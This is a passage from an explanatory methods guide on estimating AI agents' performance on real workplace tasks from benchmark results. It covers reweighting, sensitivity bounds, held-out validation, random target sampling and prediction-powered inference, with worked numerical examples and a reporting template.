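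Engstrom and colleagues then reweighted ImageNet-v2 to match ImageNet's new selection frequencies, which cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Selection frequencies based on forty people's answers are still noisy, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model of each image's true selection frequency. This left a drop of 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The exact figure depends on the model, but a different correction left a similar drop of 4.6 points. When they repeated the original matching with five people's answers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

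A simplified version of their model shows how slowly the problem goes away. If n people judge each image, the matched set is a mixture of the intended images and the unfiltered pool, and the intended share is

n / (n + c)

where c is larger when the images in the pool are more alike. With c at 4, the intended share is 71% for ten people and 91% for 40.

Errors in human time weaken reweighting, and they can also create a false gap of this kind. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent does as well on one-hour office tasks as on one-hour benchmark tasks. As in the earlier example of timing errors, every task really takes either one hour or four. The agent completes 50% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones in both settings, so there is no real gap. One person times each task, and one in ten of the recorded times is wrong.

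| | Benchmark | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that really take one hour | 900 | 100 |
| Tasks that really take four hours | 100 | 900 |
| One-hour tasks recorded as one hour | 810 | 90 |
| Four-hour tasks recorded as one hour | 10 | 90 |
| Agent's success on tasks recorded as one hour | 49.6% | 35% |
| Agent's success on tasks that two people both timed at one hour | 50% | 47% |

The agent appears to do about 15 points worse on office tasks of the same recorded length, but only because half of the office tasks recorded as taking one hour actually take four.

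Keeping only tasks that two people independently timed at one hour reduces the false gap to 3 points. Real errors in human times are often larger than in this example, so two timings may not be enough. An evaluator who can't time everything twice can have new people time a random sample of the matched tasks. In this example, 89% of the new times for benchmark tasks would be one hour, compared with 50% for office tasks, which would show that the two sets don't really match.

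## Checking an estimate and sampling the target directly

An analyst can check a reweighted estimate in three ways. Hiding part of the benchmark and predicting its results from the rest requires only computing time. A sensitivity analysis requires arithmetic and some judgment. Running the agent on real target tasks requires money and an employer's cooperation, but it is the only check that measures performance on the target directly.

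### Hiding one domain

To test the model that produced the estimates, the analyst deletes all results from one domain, refits the model, and predicts each agent's success in that domain. The error is the difference between the predicted and actual results. The analyst repeats this for every domain and compares the model's error with that of a simple guess, such as each agent's average over the other domains. If the model's error isn't lower, its features aren't improving the predictions.

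The worked example of an AI laboratory has only three tested strata, so the best available prediction for a hidden one is the agent's average on the other two. This predicts 47% for software (actual 80%), 73% for running experiments (actual 60%) and 76% for research judgment (actual 20%), an average error of 34 points. A guess about coordination, which the benchmark doesn't test at all, could easily be as wrong. That would move the estimate for the whole laboratory by 3.4 points, because coordination takes up 10% of working time.

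Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, ran this kind of test with languages instead of domains. They wrote 100 templates for school mathematics problems in each of 15 languages and generated 20 problems from each template by changing details such as names and numbers. They fitted a regression to the results of 46 model configurations. The regression's main features were the model's size, whether it reasoned before answering, how much text in the language exists on the web, and how much the language's grammar differs from English grammar.

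The regression predicted the average score in a held-out language to within 3.2 points. Its typical error for a particular model in that language was 6.0 points, 39% less than that of the simple guess. The language features accounted for 92% of the variance between languages, but only 23% of the variance specific to a model and language. They could therefore be used to predict which languages are hard, but mostly not which models struggle with which language. For example, Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, where the regression predicted 75%.

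Estimating one agent's success in an untested field is the harder of these two problems. The six-point figure is also probably optimistic, because the test problems were the same in every language, whereas legal and programming tasks differ in the work they require as well as in their wording.

A large error can mean that the hidden domain works differently from the others, or only that its results are hard for any model to predict. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) separate the two in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* by fitting a second predictive model to data from the hidden setting and comparing its error with the first model's. They gave language models seven economic decision problems, such as dividing money with a stranger, in many wordings with the same payoffs. Rules fitted to some wordings often predicted choices in a new wording worse than rules fitted to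 that wording itself. An evaluator could likewise fit a second regression to half of the hidden domain's tasks and compare its error on the other half with the original regression's.

Hiding one domain's results and predicting them from the other domains can't reveal a problem that all the domains share, because the hidden tasks are still benchmark tasks. If the benchmark's builders chose tidy, gradable tasks in every domain, an analyst may predict the hidden results very well and still be wrong about how agents perform on untidy office work.

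### Rankings and absolute scores

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) hid scaffolds instead of domains. The study used a regression fitted to other agents to predict each agent's full score on a benchmark from its results on some of the tasks. The table gives the average over up to eight benchmarks, using the best method of choosing tasks for each. An R² of 1 means the predicted scores were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than giving every agent the average score.

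| What Ndzomga hid | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

If agents' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a fall in R² from 0.90 to 0.65 raises the typical error from 4.7 points to 8.9. The rankings hardly changed. On one benchmark of web tasks, the predicted scores for a hidden scaffold had a negative R², meaning they were less accurate than guessing the average score for every agent, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. A change that affects every agent equally doesn't alter their order, so Ndzomga recommends reporting rankings when testers run only part of a benchmark.

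These tests changed the scaffold but kept each benchmark's own mix of tasks, so they are no evidence that a ranking stays the same under a new mix. Changing the mix reversed the order of agents A and B.

Other results give less reason to expect rankings to hold on new tasks. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, discuss a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The correlation between the public ranking and the ranking on hidden tasks was 0.69 for planning, based on 20 teams. For carrying out the work it was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. Even in planning, hidden scores averaged 11.3 points below public ones. Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents on all but one part of a benchmark, such as every kind of machine except hydraulic pumps, and then checking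 the ranking on the part left out.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models with four scaffolds on 15 customer service tasks. The same model's score differed by up to 27 points between scaffolds, and GPT-4o tied for first with one scaffold and came last with another. But repeating one combination under identical conditions changed its score by 13 points, so with 15 tasks, some of the changes in ranking are probably due to chance. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) left out one combination of benchmark and scaffold at a time and still concluded that rankings of the underlying models are less reliable than they look.

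Benchmark results are therefore more trustworthy for choosing between two agents than for estimating how much work an agent can do, but someone making that choice should still test the ranking on a hidden domain.

### How wrong the assumption would have to be

Reweighting assumes that an agent does as well on target tasks as on benchmark tasks in the same stratum. A sensitivity analysis works out how far this would have to fail to change a conclusion. If δₛ is the number of points by which target success falls below benchmark success in stratum s, the true rate is

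estimate − Σ Wₛ δₛ

In the worked example, the estimate for the covered work is 56.7%. The table shows how large a drop would bring it down to 50% or 40%.

| Where target success is lower | Drop needed to reach 50% | Drop needed to reach 40% |
|---|---|---|
| All three strata equally | 6.7 points | 16.7 points |
| Software only | 17 points | 43 points |
| Running experiments only | 20 points | 50 points |
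| Research judgment only | Impossible | Impossible |

A lower success rate on research judgment can't overturn either conclusion alone, because the agent succeeds at only 20% of that work, so the rate can fall by at most 20 points. A large enough drop on software could overturn either one. A drop of 24 points, the gap METR found between automatic tests and maintainers' reviews, would overturn the claim that the agent can do more than half of the covered work, but not the claim that it can do more than 40%.

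The analyst should also account for sampling error. The 95% interval for the covered work extends down to 49%, so "more than half" is doubtful even if the assumption holds exactly. A drop of 9 points in every stratum would lower the bottom of the interval to 40%.

### A bound on the error from unrecorded features

Guessing a drop for each stratum becomes awkward when there are dozens of strata, or when the weights come from a classifier. Lin and colleagues give a bound that covers these cases too. It says that the error from leaving out features is at most

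ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The values in the last column come from the worked example. The last three are assumptions, explained below.

| Term | Meaning | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical gap between the agent's benchmark results and the outcome model's predictions | Data | 0.42 |
| ν | Square root of the mean squared weight, which is larger when benchmark and target overlap less | Data | 1.24 |
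| C_Y | Square root of the share of the remaining variance in results that the missing features would explain | Assumption | 0.40 |
| C_D | Square root of the proportional rise in the mean squared weight if the analyst could also weight by the missing features | Assumption | 0.74 |
| ρ | Correlation between the changes the missing features would make to predictions and to weights | Assumption | 0.98 |

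If any of the last three terms is zero, the error is zero too, much as in the earlier formula for an omitted feature.

The bound also shows that a feature that looks unimportant on the benchmark can cause a large error. In the earlier example, vague instructions lower success by 20 points and apply to 10% of benchmark tasks but 60% of target tasks. If σ is 0.42 and the weights start out equal, vagueness explains only 2% of the variance in benchmark results, so C_Y is 0.14. An analyst who looked only at the benchmark would probably dismiss vagueness as irrelevant. But vague tasks are six times as common in the target, which makes C_D about 1.67. The product of all the terms in the bound is 0.10, which matches the 10-point error from before.

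Lin and colleagues tested adjusted estimates on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on two altered versions of it. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning required. They used a doubly robust estimator to estimate how well GPT-4.1 would do on the altered problems from its results on the originals. The estimates were too high for both versions, and the error was larger for the version that changed the reasoning.

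Most of the simpler text models used to compute weights detected almost no difference between the original problems and the harder ones, so the weights were nearly equal. The recorded features had missed the difference that mattered, even though nearly equal weights usually indicate good overlap and a large effective sample size.

### Setting the unknown terms

An analyst cannot estimate C_Y, C_D and ρ from benchmark data, because they describe features that nobody recorded. One way to choose values is to treat a recorded feature as missing and compute the three terms for it. In the worked example, the analyst can hide the stratum labels, which explain 16% of the variance in results. Weighting by them raises the mean squared weight by 54%, and the correlation is 0.98. These figures give the last three values in the table. If an unrecorded feature were as strong as the stratum labels, the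 bound would be 15 points, and the figure for the covered work could be anywhere from about 42% to 72%.

Lin and colleagues also use a richer numerical summary of each text as a stand-in for the full set of features. If some results from the target exist, an analyst can increase the product ρ × C_Y × C_D until the bound reaches the measured performance, which gives the minimum strength of the missing features.

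Without target results, choosing the product remains a judgment. The data don't rule out that unwritten background knowledge matters more than whether a task is software or research. Values from other problems are also a poor guide. When Lin and colleagues trained models to guard against missing features, performance peaked with the product at about 0.8 on one set of texts and 0.06 on another. In the worked example, those values would give bounds of 42 points and 3 points. An analyst should therefore report the product that would overturn the conclusion, along with the bound for one chosen value. A product of 0.13 would overturn the conclusion "more than half", which is less than half the product the stratum labels give.

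### Testing the agent on a random target sample

The most direct check is to draw real tasks at random from the target mix, have the agent attempt them with the tools it would use at work, and have the people who normally accept such work judge the results. The average result estimates the agent's performance on the target mix without any assumption about how benchmark tasks resemble real ones.

To estimate a share of working time, the evaluator must select tasks with probability proportional to how long they take. The laboratory's staff survey already samples tasks this way, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long task than a short one. The evaluator can draw the sample from the survey answers if someone can reconstruct each task's starting materials without including the finished work.

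Surprisingly few tasks can match a biased estimate. A standard measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the square of the bias plus the square of the standard error. Suppose that the reweighted estimate has a bias of 10 points and its standard error of 3.8. Its mean squared error is

10² + 3.8² ≈ 114

Running a random sample of n independent tasks from the target mix, once each, gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate. When that rate is near 50%, the estimate's mean squared error is 50² / n squared percentage points. This equals the reweighted estimate's mean squared error of 114 when n is 2,500 / 114, or about 22.

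| Bias of the reweighted estimate | Target tasks that match its accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 173 |
| 5 points | 63 |
| 10 points | 22 |
| 15 points | 10 |
| 20 points | 6 |

With no bias, 200 benchmark tasks give as accurate an estimate as 173 target tasks, so a laboratory that trusts its strata has little reason to sample the target. If the bias is 10 points, 22 target tasks are enough to match the benchmark estimate's accuracy. This assumes the target tasks are independent, and 22 tasks that one team did on the same project in a week would give a less accurate estimate.

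A sample of 22 target tasks may be as accurate as a poor reweighted estimate, but it is still imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 21 points on either side. It is also a weak test of the reweighted estimate. The two results would have to differ by about 22 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, or by about 12 points with 100 tasks. Close agreement on 22 tasks therefore doesn't rule out a 10-point bias.

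### Cost and confidentiality

Running the agent usually costs less than having experts prepare the tasks and judge the answers. In results Ndzomga collected, one attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and scaffold. At the top of that range, 22 tasks would cost about $700. If an expert at $100 an hour needs four hours to prepare each task and judge the answer, the expert work would cost another $8,800. Epoch AI's first test on its own work had only 11 tasks.

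Sixty-three tasks would be enough to match an estimate with a 5-point bias, and would cost about $27,000 at the same rates. That is a lot for a researcher comparing a dozen agents, but very little for a company deciding whether to reorganise a department or a regulator assessing whether an agent can do most of a laboratory's research.

Confidentiality problems are harder to solve with money. A laboratory won't give outsiders its unreleased research, and a law firm can't give them its clients' files. The employer can run the test itself and publish only the totals for each stratum, but readers then have to trust its grading. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by drawing the random sample and regrading a few of the less sensitive tasks on site.

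If the employer can't share some tasks, it must not replace them without saying so. Withholding 5 of 25 tasks leaves a fifth of the target uncovered, like coordination in the worked example. The withheld tasks may well be the hardest, since an employer's most valuable work tends to be its most secret.

### Combining the benchmark with the target sample

An analyst with both sources doesn't have to discard either. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine many cheap predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. For agents, the predictions could come from the benchmark:

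θ = (1/N) Σ μ(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))

The first sum runs over N target tasks that the agent hasn't attempted, where μ is the agent's predicted success given each task's features. The second runs over the n target tasks in the random sample, where yᵢ is the actual result. This second sum measures how far off the predictions are and corrects the average for that error.

The formula looks like the doubly robust estimator, but it measures the prediction errors on real target tasks instead of reweighted benchmark tasks. It therefore stays unbiased even if the benchmark is a bad guide, as long as the n tasks are a random sample of the target. Bad predictions only make the interval wider. The 95% interval extends on either side by

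1.96 × √(Var(y − μ) / n + Var(μ) / N)

Suppose the laboratory has descriptions of 1,000 covered tasks and tests the agent on another 50. The benchmark predicts 80%, 60% and 20% for the three strata, or 56.7% overall, but the true rates are 10 points lower in each. If the sample shows exactly that gap, the corrected estimate is 46.7%. Its standard error is 6.2 points, compared with 7.1 for the 50 results alone. Reaching 6.2 points without the predictions would take about 14 more target tasks.

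The gain is small because a task's stratum explains only about a quarter of the variance in results. Predictions can even make the estimate less precise if they vary a lot but are only weakly related to the outcomes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) address this in *PPI++* by multiplying the predictions by a number λ, which they estimate from the data. The formula ignores the predictions at λ = 0 and uses them in full at λ = 1. They write that the resulting intervals "always improve on" intervals from the measured results alone.

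That guarantee holds only for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sample too small to estimate the average well is also too small to estimate λ well. For outcomes that follow a bell curve, the paper proves that PPI++ helps only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.22 with 22 tasks and 0.14 with 50. Successes and failures don't follow a bell curve, so these are rough guides, but the correlation of 0.49 in the laboratory example is well above both. The paper also found that estimating λ and the average from the same results tends to make the intervals too narrow.

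Enevoldsen and colleagues' results show that a tiny target sample can give a misleading estimate. They added a few templates from the hidden language to their regression and measured the error for one model.

| Templates from the hidden language | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 points |
| 1 | 8.4 points |
| 2 | 7.0 points |
| 5 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 2.7 points |

Adding results from only one or two templates made the predictions worse, presumably because a model's luck on those templates outweighed the information from the features. As with repeated runs of one task, more problems from the same template would hardly have helped. With all 100 templates and 20 problems from each, even unlimited extra problems from those templates would have cut the standard error by at most 3.4%.

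### Dividing the sample among strata

A random sample of 50 tasks might by chance include too many software tasks. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the number of tasks drawn from each stratum in proportion to its known share of the target, then weighting each stratum's average result by that share.

In the laboratory example, this is as accurate as prediction-powered inference, with the same standard error of 6.2 points, and the calculation is simple enough to check by hand. The predictions there are the same for every task in a stratum, so they can't improve the estimate once the sample has the right number of tasks from each stratum. They would help only if they also distinguished tasks within a stratum, for example by length or by an earlier agent's results.

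Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found much the same with real data in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They estimated average human ratings of model outputs from automatic scores for every output and human ratings for a sample. Once they had grouped the outputs into ten bands by score and sampled each band in proportion to its size, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Ten bands would be too many for the much smaller samples likely for agents, but the same logic applies to three or four.

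Correcting each stratum separately is more useful when the predictions are worse in some strata than in others. In simulations, *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) found clear gains in that case and almost none when the strata were alike. An agent's benchmark results may well predict its software work better than its research judgment.

Sampling can be more efficient when strata with more variable outcomes get more than their proportional share of tasks. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes a classical rule for this, Neyman allocation, which makes each stratum's number of tasks proportional to Wₛ × σₛ, where σₛ is the standard deviation of results within the stratum. Using the benchmark's success rates, the laboratory would draw 36% of its sample from software, 38% from experiments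 and 26% from judgment, instead of 39%, 33% and 28%. This would cut the variance by only about 1%, because success rates of 20%, 60% and 80% have similar standard deviations.

The rule makes a real difference, but is also risky, when the agent seems almost certain to succeed or fail in some stratum. If the benchmark shows 98% success in a stratum, the rule assigns it very few tasks. If the true rate there is 60%, the sample will be too small where the benchmark is wrong. Liu and colleagues saw this happen when human ratings varied widely despite confident automatic scores.

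Liu and colleagues also tried learning the allocation from a small first round of ratings. In their most favourable version, this lowered the error for 17 of 19 systems on one dataset, but in only one of eight configurations on the others. The 95% intervals for the 19 systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting with proportional sampling, and an evaluator with 50 tasks has little reason to use another method.

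The exception is a stratum that the benchmark leaves out. A proportional sample of 50 from the whole laboratory would include five coordination tasks. Five results measure coordination poorly, with a standard error of about 22 points, but because coordination is only 10% of the laboratory's work, they add only about 2 points of uncertainty to the overall estimate. Without them, the laboratory can say only that coordination adds between 0 and 10 points. If it can run only a handful of target tasks and has good reason to trust its estimates for the other strata, it should choose coordination tasks.

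### What to report

A reader can judge a reweighted estimate only with the figures behind it. For the worked example, with the 50-task sample of covered work, a report could state:

| Item | Entry for the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of working time spent on tasks that the agent completes acceptably in one attempt, with the model version, tools, budget and definition of "acceptably" |
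| Source of the weights | Survey of 100 staff at 50 random moments each, with its date and the AI tools then in use |
| Uncovered share | Coordination, 10% of working time |
| Estimate for the covered work | 56.7%, with a 95% interval of 49% to 64% |
| Effective sample size | 130 of 200 tasks, or 59 if the tasks come in related families of five |
| Range under sensitivity analysis | 42% to 72% if an unrecorded feature is as strong as the stratum labels; the estimate falls to 50% if target success is 6.7 points lower in every stratum |
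| Validation | Average error of 34 points when predicting a hidden stratum; 47% success on 50 target tasks, with a 95% interval of 35% to 59% |

The headline figure here should be the 47% from the target sample rather than the 56.7% from the benchmark, because only the benchmark estimate assumes that benchmark tasks are as hard as the laboratory's own. The two intervals overlap, so the sample doesn't prove that the benchmark estimate is biased.

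The analyst should write down the strata, the weights and the largest plausible drop before anyone runs the agent on target tasks. If the analyst then adjusts the strata until the reweighted estimate agrees with the sample, testing the adjusted method will require a new sample.
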